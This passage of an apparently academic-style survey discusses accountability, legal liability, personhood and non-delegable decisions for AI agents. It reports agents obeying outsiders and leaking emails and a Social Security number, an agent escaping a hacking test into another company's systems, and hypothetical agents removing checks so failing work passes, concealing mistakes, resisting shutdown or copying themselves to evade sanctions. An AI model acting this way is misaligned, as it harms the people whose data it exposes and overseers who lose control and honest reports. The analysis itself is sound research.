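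Shapira and colleagues also found that the agents did not reliably behave as if they answered to their owners. They carried out most requests from other people that did not look harmful. When an outsider claimed to be short of time, one agent, Ash, gave him a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. Another agent refused to reveal a Social Security number from an email but then disclosed the full email, including the number.

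Shapira and colleagues explain this partly by the agents' lack of a "stakeholder model", a stable representation of whom the agent serves and what it owes to everyone else. The agents tended to satisfy whoever had spoken most recently, urgently or forcefully. Part of the problem is that a language model receives both its owner's instructions and a stranger's email as text, and a stranger can easily fake a line identifying the owner.

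This deference also makes it hard to question an agent properly. After Ash published some researchers' names without their consent, one researcher rejected every attempt to make amends as inadequate. Ash made increasingly large concessions, including deleting its memory, and eventually agreed to leave the server. An agent that gives in to any accuser is not accountable to anyone in particular, whereas a clerk facing an audit committee can object that a demand goes too far or that the person making it has no authority to make it.

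The researchers were looking for failures, not measuring how common they were, and the software was an early version with many bugs. Some agents did better. Two refused to believe a researcher who emailed them posing as their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. However, they checked this by asking the account that had supposedly been stolen. Two agents also discussed a researcher who had made similar requests to both, and the more compliant one decided to be stricter. Better models and identity checks may fix many of these problems, though Shapira and colleagues think some may require a different design.

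### Consequences that fall on other people

DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that the last part of the accountability relation, consequences, is missing. Suppose a laboratory asks an agent to fix a physics simulation that keeps failing. The agent could get it to finish by loosening a tolerance or removing the check that reveals the fault. A scientist tempted to do the same knows that it could damage their career, but the agent has no career. Its operators can retrain it, restrict its tools or shut it down, but DeBardeleben regards these as engineering repairs. Institutional consequences don't restrain the agent when it chooses what to do, because they fall on the people around it.

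Better foresight would not change this. An agent might predict that a looser tolerance will hide a fault and choose it anyway, because its task is to make the simulation finish. Engineers could try to give agents something to lose, such as a reputation. DeBardeleben accepts that this might work in principle, but warns that an agent wanting to protect its position might conceal its mistakes or resist being shut down. People conceal mistakes for the same reason, which suggests that deterrence works only when someone else is likely to discover them.

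In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke out of a test of its hacking skills and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days. DeBardeleben objects to calling this agent rogue, because it was still pursuing the goal it had been given. OpenAI had told it to attempt advanced attacks, made it less likely to refuse, and relied on a barrier that failed. An inquiry would learn more by questioning the people who made those choices than by questioning the agent.

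Nguyen and colleagues argue that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability impossible. Drawing on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, they identify 20 conditions that do this and find 17 of them in OpenClaw. One condition is that an AI system lacks the capacities that moral accountability requires. They think it follows that sanctions cannot work on such a system.

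Companies cast doubt on that inference, because fines influence them whether or not they feel anything. Some of the other conditions, such as putting profit first or not knowing about ethical guidelines, look like obstacles that effort could remove. Nguyen and colleagues accept that accountability may become possible if the arrangement changes. Their claim still implies that better explanations from the agent would not have been enough in the Matplotlib case, where the operator was out of reach.

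If consequences are meant to deter, they have to matter to the agent, and DeBardeleben is right that nothing deters an agent with nothing at stake. If they are meant to correct the agent or prevent further harm, restricting it may be enough. Correction alone is not accountability, since a mechanic can correct faulty brakes. But unlike brakes, an agent can answer questions and change its conduct in response to what the forum tells it. This is a limited form of accountability, and it depends on people who can check the answers and enforce the changes.

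### Whether an agent can give its word

An account is normally a set of claims that the speaker stands behind. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that machines cannot make such claims. Their argument draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom:

1. To assert something is to take on a commitment to defend it with reasons.
2. Only a being that others can hold responsible can take on such a commitment.
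3. Machines cannot be held responsible for what they do.
4. So machines cannot assert anything, and their outputs are not testimony.

Brandom imagines a parrot that has learned to squawk "That is red" whenever it sees something red. A listener can infer that something red is nearby, as they could from a light sensor. But the parrot has not claimed anything, because it does not know that red things are coloured or that they are not green. Sparrow and Flenady think AI outputs are like these squawks and become testimony only when a person vouches for them, perhaps after watching the system's performance over time. If the output is wrong, that person cannot discharge their responsibility by citing the machine. There is a testimony gap when nobody can vouch for an output, or when others hold a person responsible for an output that person had no way to check.

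Sparrow and Flenady also say that machine outputs by themselves give us no reason to believe anything, which seems too strong. They allow that people can draw conclusions from a reliable parrot, and a thermometer gives someone a reason to believe it is cold even if they have never met its maker. But the thermometer cannot answer for a wrong reading. So a forum could treat an agent's account of its conduct as evidence, like a log, but could not rely on the agent's word as it might on a witness's.

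The comparison with a parrot is also less apt than it was. Sparrow and Flenady acknowledge that a chatbot can work out that red things are coloured, but add that it cannot stop at a red light. AI agents do act, and people can compare their actions with their words, as Ash's owner did. The argument therefore rests mainly on the premise that machines cannot be responsible. It also depends on which kind of responsibility an assertion requires. A company may have to defend a statement from its annual report in court, which suggests that an institution can make a body answerable for its words without settling whether that body is a moral agent. Sparrow and Flenady could reply that people inside the company vouch for the report.

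Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* is about what speakers owe to particular people. Someone who promises to mow a neighbour's lawn owes it to that neighbour, who has a special standing to complain if the job isn't done. Similarly, a speaker who asserts something false owes the listener an apology or an excuse. When a chatbot makes what looks like a promise, the user seems to be owed something, but it is unclear who owes it.

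Many philosophers reply that the chatbot is a proxy and that its owner or maker speaks through it. Löhr accepts this for simple purchases. If a user orders chocolate through Amazon's assistant Alexa and receives socks, Amazon owes the apology. But Löhr imagines a future Alexa that Amazon sells as still learning and bound to make mistakes for about a year. The user asks it to turn on the oven at six. It agrees but fails to do so, and the user comes home to cold food. The device is not defective and Amazon could not have controlled what it did, so Löhr thinks neither Amazon nor its engineers broke a promise. We then have to either extend the idea of responsibility to some chatbots or accept that they do not really speak and that we have no words for what they do. Löhr prefers the first.

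The second option is less drastic than it sounds. People say that an alarm clock failed to wake them without thinking that it broke a promise, and the owner of the learning Alexa could talk about the oven in the same way. A shop can be bound by what a sales assistant tells a customer even if the manager would never have approved it, and courts have begun to treat chatbots similarly. This counts against Löhr's assumption that a company is bound only by what it can control or foresee.

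### When a company's software gets it wrong

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction after buying a ticket. The airline's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused a refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, holding that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. It awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

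The decision does not bind other courts, but it shows how existing law can supply the party that Löhr thinks is missing. A German court took a similar approach in June 2026, when it held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that the court rejected the defence that users could check for themselves and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business. This makes Google more like a newspaper, which chooses what to print, than a phone company, which carries what other people say.

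Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law does not make anyone automatically liable, and the defendant can still argue, for example, that the harm was unforeseeable. If it applied to MJ Rathbun's operator, the operator could not use the agent's autonomy as a defence, but could still argue that nobody could have expected an agent told to fix bugs to attack a volunteer.

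### Who is liable in December 2026

These cases were relatively simple because a company had put the software on its own website. The law is less clear when an agent acts on its own against strangers. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, found no clear legal answer in August, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of containment and hacked other companies.

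The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules for AI. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report in which legal experts doubted that current law can handle such cases. The main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. It is also unclear whether the developer of the model or the business that used it should pay. According to Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, without anyone being liable.

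Two proposals in Congress would put more of the burden on developers. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make them liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would make them responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. A careful developer could still avoid paying under the Hawley–Murphy bill, so some victims would get nothing under it. Trahan's draft would cover more victims, but it would not close any gap in blame, because developers would have to pay whether or not they were at fault. On 2 December, *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) still found essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

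European Union member states have to apply a revised product liability directive from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so a manufacturer may have to pay for injury, damaged property or lost data caused by a defect, even if it was not careless. The directive does not cover harm to reputation, so it would do little for a person in Shambaugh's position, who would probably have to sue the operator for defamation. In the United States, the plaintiff would usually have to identify the operator and prove at least negligence. Suing the people who wrote OpenClaw would also be difficult, because its licence disclaims liability.

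Three researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, suggest sorting AI systems as medieval English law sorted dogs and their wild relatives. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, describes their scheme, which depends on how dangerous a system is and whether somebody can be held accountable for it:

| | Someone is accountable | Nobody clearly is |
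|---|---|---|
| **Lower risk** | Pomeranian: a city's advice chatbot | Fox: a free model that thousands of people copy and modify |
| **Higher risk** | Pit bull: software that ranks emergency patients | Wolf: agents that earn money and create further agents |

New York's MyCity chatbot told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. Nobody at City Hall wrote that advice, but if the owner of an AI system must answer for what it does, the city would still have to correct the advice and compensate anyone it harmed. AI agents without owners are the hard case because there is no owner to sue.

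### Making the agent a legal person

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to become common. An agent might earn enough to pay for its own server, keep running after its owner dies, and then do harm. They propose that the law could treat the agent itself as a person for some purposes. They see personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society grants because doing so is useful, and it can grant some without the others. An agent could own money and be sued without having a vote, and nobody would first have to decide whether it was conscious.

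The models that Leibo and colleagues consider for AI agents include ships and a river. Shipowners are often abroad or hidden behind other companies, so maritime law lets a court seize the ship itself and sell it to pay a claim. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, in recognition of its place as an ancestor of the local Māori people, and this status mainly protects the river. The ship's status mainly imposes duties, and it is the model they have in mind for an AI agent without an owner.

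A company is the most familiar model. It has a registered name and address, so people know whom to sue, and it has assets that a court can take. But software could escape past liabilities more easily than a company can. Leibo and colleagues warn that an agent facing a penalty could copy itself and obtain new credentials. They compare this to a phoenix company, which people set up to carry on a business while leaving the old company's debts behind. A court can at least pursue the directors of a phoenix company. Seizing an agent's software would not help a creditor much either, since software, unlike a ship, can be copied, and one copy is worth little if others are still running.

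Leibo and colleagues therefore want to make identity costly for agents. An agent might have to register and put up money that it would lose if it broke the rules, and language model providers could check whether it was under a sanction before serving it. The forfeited money could provide compensation even if the agent did not care about losing it. But the threat of losing it would deter the agent only if the agent changed its behaviour to avoid the loss, which brings back DeBardeleben's worry about agents that protect themselves.

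Schiavi, writing in Undark, thinks that granting even limited personhood would formalise the responsibility laundering he warns against, by giving people an official way to blame the agent. Like Leibo and colleagues, he regards personhood as a social tool rather than a fact about an entity's inner nature, so they disagree mainly about the effects of granting it. He borrows the idea of moral residue from medicine, where a doctor who has made a justified but painful decision may still feel responsible for what follows. An agent can generate expressions of regret, but Schiavi thinks it cannot repair the damage or live with the aftermath.

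One of Leibo and colleagues' own examples shows how legal personhood for AI agents could protect their owners from liability. Roman slave owners could give a slave a fund, the *peculium*, to trade with, and were liable only up to the value of the fund. A modern version might require an agent to have capital or insurance. If it also capped what the owner had to pay, an operator could give an agent a small sum and lose no more than that, whatever the agent did. The danger is smaller if personhood lets victims claim against the agent's funds and still sue any owner or developer they can find. Leibo and colleagues are most concerned with agents whose owner or developer can't be found, but an operator who wanted to avoid liability would have a reason to make their agent look like one of these.

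Idaho ruled out personhood for AI in 2022, and Utah did so in 2024. Utah's law also covers land, bodies of water, plants and animals, so it excludes the New Zealand model too. These laws make it harder for an operator to blame an agent as if it were a separate person, as Air Canada seemed to do with its chatbot. However, they do not give victims anyone else to sue when an agent's owner has died or cannot be traced.

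## Arguments that some decisions cannot be delegated to AI

Some philosophers think it would be wrong to let an AI agent sentence a defendant or choose a patient's treatment, even if it chose well and courts could always find whoever runs it and make them pay for any harm it does. They sometimes call these decisions "non-delegable", which can mean at least three things. The retention claim is that whoever delegates a decision to AI stays responsible for it. The prohibition claim is that people must not delegate certain decisions to AI. The impossibility claim is that, for certain acts, if an AI system does the work, nobody has performed the act at all.

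### Duties, votes and vows

Lawyers use "non-delegable" to make a retention claim. In July 2000, a ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson. She alleged that the swimming teacher and the lifeguard had been careless. Both had been supplied by an independent contractor rather than employed by the council that ran her school, and English law does not normally make people liable for the carelessness of contractors they hire. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the UK Supreme Court had to decide whether the council only had to be careful itself or also had to ensure that anyone it used was careful. The court held that the council had the wider duty and let her claim go ahead.

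Lord Sumption, who gave the main judgment, explained that a non-delegable duty comes from an existing relationship and is personal to whoever has it. It tends to arise when a vulnerable person is in another's protective custody, as a pupil is in a school's, and the custodian passes their care to someone else. The work "may well be delegable, and usually is", but the duty stays with the custodian. A non-delegable duty in this sense therefore does not prevent the work from being delegated. A hospital with such a duty could let software choose drug doses, as long as it accepted liability for careless work.

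Even this duty does not guarantee safety. Lord Sumption quoted a nineteenth-century judgment about a wall between two houses. The owner had to see that the builders used reasonable skill and care, but did not have to ensure that they did no damage. If an AI system harmed a patient even though everyone who built, tested and ran it had taken reasonable care, a court might find that the hospital had done its duty.

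The retention claim can also be a moral claim. Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, bases it on the fact that machines need a person to start them. In an automated factory, somebody presses a button and robots build a car. If the robots follow the plan, the person who pressed the button is responsible for the result. If a part is missing and the robots redesign the car to do without it, Calderonio admits that it may be too much to hold the person entirely responsible, but does not think the robots are responsible either, because they only executed a program. *Woodland* avoids this difficulty because the council's duty came from its relationship with the child and not from control over what happened in the pool, though such a relationship is a good basis for liability and a weaker one for blame.

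Some acts count only if a particular person does them. If a man's assistant writes and sends his sister an apology that he never reads, he has not apologised to her. In a few places a stand-in can speak someone's wedding vows, but nobody else can keep them. A human assistant couldn't do these things either, so the limit doesn't come from the shortcomings of AI. The man could still ask a friend or a chatbot to suggest some wording, and he would be apologising if he meant what he sent.

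The prohibition claim covers decisions that someone else could make but shouldn't. A juror could let her brother decide how she votes. If nobody found out, her vote would count, but she would have wronged the defendant. The arguments against AI judges and doctors are mostly arguments for a prohibition, though some of them start from claims about retention or impossibility.

### Bearing the weight of a decision

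Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues for a prohibition in some cases where a decision affects a person's most basic interests, such as a life sentence or a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person who faces such a decision is entitled to recognition respect.
2. They receive it only if someone bears the moral weight of the decision.
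3. Only a moral agent can bear that weight.
4. AI systems are not moral agents.
5. So leaving the decision to an AI system wrongs the person, even if the decision is correct.

Recognition respect is Stephen Darwall's term for the respect owed to every person simply as a person. It differs from admiration, since a judge may find nothing to admire in a murderer and still owe him this respect.

To bear the weight of a decision about a particular person is to accept it as one's own, knowing what it will do to that person's life. Someone who only reports a system's conclusion does not do this. Susienka thinks that anyone making such a decision should feel something, and that we would have reason to worry about a judge who did not. Judges and doctors also have duties to particular people because of their roles, so she adds that even if an AI system could bear the weight, there would still be a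 question of whether people should pass their duties to something that does not stand in those relationships.

Susienka distinguishes this problem from a responsibility gap. Writers on gaps mostly ask who is accountable when something goes wrong. In her cases, the judge or doctor fails to take up a responsibility that everyone knows is theirs, even if nothing goes wrong. On her view, a defendant who gets the right sentence from a machine still has a complaint against the court, although there is no error to blame anyone for. Offering compensation for mistakes would not answer that complaint.

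She does not want an absolute ban. People might reasonably decide that AI is the best option in some cases, such as when the alternative is a long delay, and she thinks public debate should settle where to draw the line. So the wrong she describes is serious, but other considerations can outweigh it.

Susienka's second premise is open to doubt because laws already settle many important matters without anyone weighing the individual case. The psychologist Barry Schwartz and the political scientist Kenneth Sharpe describe a case heard by Lois Forer, a judge in Pennsylvania. A man had lost his job, panicked about feeding his family and robbed a taxi driver with a toy gun. Forer gave him less than the minimum sentence and let him out to work during the day. The prosecution appealed, a higher court insisted on the minimum, and Forer imposed it and then resigned. She evidently felt the weight of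 the second sentence, but it was not her decision. If an automated sentence denies the defendant respect, a compulsory one seems to do so too. Susienka could accept this, but her objection would then apply to any mechanical decision, whether or not a computer makes it.

Susienka also complains that AI systems judge people by statistics about others, such as those who share their postcode, and that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case". The last claim goes too far, because a doctor who knows that a drug helps nine in ten patients with a condition has learned something useful about the next one. The complaint is more convincing against systems that use only a few facts about each person, as risk scores like COMPAS do. It applies less well to a language model, which can read a defendant's whole file, including an employer's letter and a report on his childhood, although it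 may still weigh these badly.

### Whether a machine could judge

Susienka supports her claim about what machines lack by drawing on the debate about autonomous weapons. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, argued that a machine could exercise moral judgement only if people could reduce it to a list of rules, and that they can't. They based the second claim partly on the philosopher John McDowell's view that however carefully someone wrote such rules, applying them mechanically would sometimes seem wrong. For example, a hospital might allow only relatives to visit intensive care, and then a dying patient asks for the neighbour who has looked after her for years.

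McDowell may well be right about rules, but machines do not need a list of them. *Should We Stop Killer Robots* (2015), a post on John Danaher's blog Philosophical Disquisitions, objected that a machine could learn from many examples instead. Language models largely learn this way, and they can easily suggest making an exception for the neighbour.

McDowell was writing about rules that a person could write down and apply mechanically, so his point does not settle what a trained network can do. A defender of the argument could reply that a trained network is still a code, because it consists of numbers and arithmetic. But in that sense a brain may follow a code too, since its cells obey physical laws.

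Purves and colleagues also list several abilities and think that moral judgement requires at least one of them. The list includes adjusting principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together, seeing certain facts as moral considerations, having moral imagination, and having moral experiences that feel a certain way. They think machines cannot have any of these abilities, even in principle. If adjusting principles to cases is enough, researchers can test how well a system does it. But if moral judgement requires felt experience, the argument depends on whether machines are conscious, and it faces the same difficulties as Véliz's case against moral zombies.

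Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, reaches a similar conclusion with an argument that also covers systems that learn. Following the philosopher Raimond Gaita, he argues that ethics is personal in a way that science is not. He imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma. With more treatment, the father will probably live for another ten years in poorer health. Without it, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app, trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, that reproduces the advice of a panel of experts. He does what it suggests and sleeps well that night.

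Sparrow thinks Adam's reasoning is shallow when he relies on an app to decide about his father. Nobody would say this about Brian, who uses an app to work out his mortgage payments, or Charles, who lets a mechanic diagnose his car. Anyone good at arithmetic could do Brian's sum, and nothing would be lost. But Adam has to make his decision himself, and if he regrets it, his remorse will be about what he did, not what the app suggested. He may take advice, but its force depends partly on the life of the person giving it. Someone who has faced the same choice can tell Adam things that would sound glib from a stranger, even in the same words. A machine has no such life, and Sparrow finds it hard to imagine that one could ever feel remorse.

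The example supports the retention claim well, since Adam plainly stays responsible. It gives less support to a prohibition aimed specifically at AI, because Adam would be just as shallow if he phoned a panel of human ethicists and obeyed them without thinking. The choice is also his partly because the patient is his father, whereas courts try to minimize how much it matters which judge hears a case. A defendant could fairly object if his sentence depended on the judge's life history. Sparrow might reply that the judge still has to live with the sentence. That explains why the decision is serious for the judge, but we need something like Susienka's appeal to respect to explain why it matters to the defendant that the judge has to live with it.

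Sparrow also holds that we can justifiably attribute remorse only to beings whose faces and bodies are about as expressive as ours. This looks too strict, because a person with near-total paralysis can feel remorse, and what they slowly spell out may give us good reason to believe that they do.

He concludes that the designers or users of an AI system, or both, will be responsible for whatever it does, even in situations they could not anticipate. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier argument that neither the programmers nor the commanding officer could fairly be held responsible for an autonomous weapon.

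Torrecilla Pinero argues most directly that delegation is impossible, calling moral judgement "constitutively personal and therefore non-delegable". On this view, a judge or doctor can use software to help them deliberate, but if they hand over the decision, nobody judges. The argument starts from five axioms: persons are different from things, a person is an end and not just a means, no procedure can replace practical wisdom, responsibility is part of what makes someone a person, and persons can begin something new.

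This argument assumes that no procedure can replace practical wisdom, so it will not persuade anyone who doubts that. Even if only persons can judge, some decisions may not need a judgement. A machine that issues parking fines does not judge the drivers, and few people object. If software sent a man to prison, then on Torrecilla Pinero's view nobody would have judged him, but he would still be in prison. To show that this is wrong, one has to add a prohibition on imprisoning anyone who has not been judged by a person, and that prohibition needs its own defence.

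### Right answers without the right reasons

Purves and colleagues' second argument is meant to apply even if a machine always chooses correctly. They imagine a racist who joins the army because he wants to kill people of a certain ethnicity. His country is fighting a just war against them, and he obeys all the rules, so he kills only people whom a good soldier might kill. There still seems to be something wrong with sending him to fight. They think the same is true of sending a sociopath, who hates nobody but is unmoved by moral reasons, and they think an autonomous weapon is like the sociopath.

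They accept that large enough benefits could outweigh this. Danaher illustrates what may be at stake by comparing a soldier who understands morality but picks the wrong target 20% of the time with a machine that understands nothing but picks the wrong target 5% of the time. Anyone who prefers the soldier has to justify the additional deaths his mistakes would cause.

The argument can be extended to courts. A defendant has grounds to complain about a judge who passes the correct sentence out of racial hatred. But the complaint is about the judge's bad reason, and a machine that acts for no reasons has no bad ones, though it may reproduce biases in its training data. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) uses a similar point to defend autonomous weapons. Real soldiers do not always act for the right reasons, so a machine that cannot act for the wrong ones may be better. If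 we consider reasons for acting alone, we should prefer human troops only if we assume they are ideal.

Purves and Jenkins have since acknowledged part of the difficulty. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, they and Skerker write that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter much whether a soldier is killed by a machine or by another soldier.

Judges fall short of the ideal too. Suppose a tired judge signs a clerk's draft sentence without reading the file. Whether the judge bears the weight of the decision depends on what bearing it means. If it means having a state of mind that includes attending to the defendant and feeling how serious the sentence is, the judge fails to bear it, and the defendant gets no more recognition than he would from a machine. If it means being answerable for the decision, whatever the judge feels, then the judge does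 bear it, but so does a judge who signs an AI system's draft sentence without reading it.

Susienka seems to want both, since she describes a moral agent who endorses the decision while aware of what it means for the person. That standard is sensible, but it means that having a human decide does not guarantee respect. Her best reply is probably that the tired judge had a duty to pay attention and could have done so. The defendant can point out this failure and ask for a new hearing. A machine has no such duty, so it would not have broken one by failing to pay attention to him in her sense.

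This reply shows that a careless judge differs from a machine, but the difference may not help the defendant much. If he doesn't know that the judge never read the file, or cannot afford to appeal, he will serve the sentence. The case for human judges is therefore strongest where they have time to read the files and somebody checks that they do.

### A human signature

Susienka doubts that having a human approve an AI system's recommendations would protect people's dignity in practice, though she finds the compromise reasonable at first sight. Supervisors may be reluctant to overrule a system, particularly when their employer bought it to save time. She quotes a 2019 Council of Europe report by the legal scholar Karen Yeung, which warned that they may become "moral crumple zones", who absorb the blame for a system they only partly control. According to Susienka, courts have often used COMPAS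 as if it were the whole decision, although it was supposed to be one consideration among several.

These doubts are about what people will do, and they don't show that human approval could never be enough. Her own account suggests that it sometimes would be. If bearing the weight of a decision means endorsing it for a particular person while aware of what it means for them, a judge can do that no matter who wrote the first draft. Judges already adopt drafts by their clerks, and people don't generally think the clerk has passed sentence if the judge read the file, considered the alternatives and agreed.

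Her argument permits AI recommendations, but only if the person who approves them really decides. That person would need enough time to read the file, the power to reject the recommendation without being penalised, and enough understanding to defend the result to the defendant in their own words. A court could test whether judges meet this standard by occasionally inserting a recommendation that is clearly wrong, and correcting it before it took effect if nobody noticed. Counting how often judges overrule the system would be a weaker test, because even judges who really decide might rarely overrule a system that is nearly always right.

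This would make AI much less attractive as a way to save money. If a doctor needs twenty minutes to understand a patient's case well enough to endorse a treatment, a system that recommends one in two seconds barely shortens the wait for patients. It might still improve the decisions, for instance by pointing out a drug interaction the doctor missed.

### Defendants who prefer the machine

A defendant from a group that local judges have treated badly for decades might prefer to have an AI system sentence him. Susienka does not want to stop people from choosing an AI judge. This fits her argument, because others owe the defendant recognition respect, and people can usually release others from what they are owed, as when a patient tells her doctor that she would rather not hear her prognosis. Forcing a human judge on him for the sake of his dignity would override his own view of what respectful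 treatment requires.

But his choice does not prove that he loses nothing. He may prefer a fair judge to a machine, and a machine to a biased judge, but know that he will not get a fair judge. Susienka makes a similar point about a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans supported replacing some legislators with AI. She thinks people should ask how far mistrust and division explain such answers before treating them as a reason to use more AI.

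A court's delays could also make the choice less free. If defendants could get a sentence from the machine the same afternoon but had to wait two years for a human judge, many of those in custody would choose the machine whatever they thought about dignity. Susienka also notes that judges owe justice and respect to victims as well as defendants, and a defendant who gives up his own claim to a human decision cannot give up the victim's.

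### What delegating does to the person who delegates

Susienka also argues that, whatever the defendant wants, people who hand over serious decisions damage their own dignity, because they stop using the abilities that let them take responsibility for themselves and their society. A judge who has to apply a harsh law to the person in front of her may begin to ask whether the law is right. If a machine applies it, fewer people will face that question. Susienka follows the philosopher John Dewey, who thought that democracy declines when citizens stop feeling responsible for what their society does.

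Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman defend a similar view using Aristotle's idea of phronesis, or practical wisdom, which is the ability to see what a particular situation calls for. Yang (2026), in *Against Moral Deference*, summarises the argument in steps that come to roughly this:

1. People live well partly by using reason well, and practical wisdom is a central part of that.
2. They become wise and good by repeatedly making practical judgements.
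3. AI is taking over many of the decisions in which they would make such judgements, such as whom to hire or lend to.
4. So AI threatens people's ability to live well, even if its decisions are fairer than theirs.

People learn to be generous by often deciding how much to give, to whom and when. Someone whose software made all these decisions might give the right amount every year without ever becoming generous.

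Yang replies that people will not hand over as much as Eisikovits and Feldman fear. He argues that even a very advanced machine could not be responsible for its decisions, because it would lack the trained feelings, such as pity and shame, through which people notice what matters morally. Since people cannot pass responsibility to the machine, they have a reason to keep thinking for themselves, and arguing with it might make them wiser.

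People often stop paying attention to things they are still responsible for, so keeping a person responsible for a decision does not ensure that they think about it. MJ Rathbun's operator, for example, had good reason to read the agent's posts but by their own account did not. Yeung also worries that human supervisors take the blame for decisions they have largely stopped making. Responsibility encourages people to think only if they expect somebody to question them and have time to prepare an answer.

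A better reply is that the argument from practical wisdom does not show which decisions people should keep. A judge who no longer has to calculate release dates may have more time to think about sentences. A manager who lets software choose between job applicants may still get plenty of practice at judging people at work and at home. To support a prohibition, the argument would have to show that making a certain kind of decision teaches people something they could not learn elsewhere. Sentencing may teach judges something of this kind, but whether it does is partly a question for psychologists.

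It is also uncomfortable to give a defendant a worse decision so that judges can stay in practice. Hospitals accept a similar trade-off when they let trainee surgeons operate, although a senior surgeon might do it slightly better, because otherwise there would eventually be no senior surgeons. But they supervise the trainees closely, and patients can often ask for somebody else. Courts could likewise reserve some sentencing for human judges, so that people would still be able to tell when a machine had got a sentence wrong. They would then owe the defendant a similar safeguard, such as a quick review if the judge's sentence was much harsher than the one the machine would have given.

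## Decisions made in the name of the public

A bank that refuses a woman a loan and a welfare office that refuses her a benefit may do her equal harm, and both may rely on the same kind of software. She can try another bank, but only one office can grant the benefit, and its powers come from citizens, including her. People in a democracy therefore expect more from officials than from bankers. Officials owe reasons for their decisions, anyone affected can challenge those decisions before a court or tribunal, and voters can remove the politicians in charge. Susienka's argument about dignity concerned what a court owes the person it sentences. Another argument concerns the citizens in whose name the court acts, and it applies to many more decisions.

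### Acting in citizens' name

The legal scholars Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel developed this argument to oppose private prisons and mercenary armies. In *Reclaiming the Public*, they want an objection that would remain even if private prisons were better run. Critics usually complain that these prisons treat inmates badly or save no money, but a stricter contract might solve those problems. Dorfman and Harel see the same weakness in defending public institutions as more efficient or more loyal to the general interest, since a company or an AI system might one day do better on both counts.

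Their own view is that public institutions act in citizens' name and not merely for them. Parents often act for their children, but the decisions are still the parents' own. When officials act in citizens' name, their decisions reflect the citizens' outlook, and citizens share responsibility for them. Nobody can blame or prosecute a citizen for what her government does, but she cannot treat it as none of her business either. Applied to prisons, the argument runs roughly as follows:

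1. To punish someone is to condemn them on behalf of the political community.
2. An act counts as the community's only if the person who performs it defers to the community's judgement instead of following their own.
3. Officials can defer in this way because they belong to a shared practice of working out what the public interest requires, and politicians can step in and change that practice.
4. A private contractor's staff do not belong to such a practice.
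5. So a contractor who locks up a convict does not punish him, even if the contractor does exactly what the state ordered.

In *The Case Against Privatization* (2012), Dorfman and Harel argue that private individuals can conform to the state's order but cannot execute it. No order covers everything, so a guard has to decide, for example, whether a prisoner's insult deserves a night in isolation. A public guard draws on a practice that citizens can influence through the politicians they elect, while a contractor's guard has only the contract and his own judgement.

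Dorfman and Harel make a weaker claim about services that private firms can provide. In *Against Privatization as Such* (2015) they argue that privatisation cuts the link between citizens and decisions, which erodes people's political engagement and their sense of shared responsibility. This harm should be weighed against the benefits of privatisation, but it is not a reason for a ban. It is also easy to overlook, because each transfer may do little harm even if a hundred of them do a great deal.

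Volokh (2026), in *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?*, doubts that anyone can act in citizens' name in this sense. If a friend listens carefully to your hints and buys you a present, the choice is still your friend's. Millions of citizens who disagree with each other are much harder to represent than one person. Volokh also points out that the argument seems to condemn institutions most people accept, such as juries. A guilty verdict looks like an act of the state, even though jurors are private citizens who apply their own views of what is reasonable, have no continuing practice in common with other juries, and must not take instructions from politicians.

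Dorfman and Harel accept independent agencies, such as election commissions, that politicians cannot direct, because they think a political community may have good reasons to shield experts from politics. Volokh worries that this exception could become so broad that little of the rule remains. The exception is a particular problem for anyone who wants to use the theory against AI. If a parliament may put experts beyond political control because they decide better, it is not obvious why it may not do the same with software. Dorfman and Harel could answer that the experts still belong to a community whose members argue with each other about the public interest. But then their argument would depend mainly on that community, and political control would matter less than they suggested.

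They also concede that employees of a private firm who met the same conditions could count as public officials, though they call this case "fantastic". Volokh concludes that they oppose certain kinds of organisation, whoever owns them. Göran Duus-Otterström and Andrei Poama similarly object that the arguments against private prisons count just as much against public ones.

### Whether an AI decision can be public

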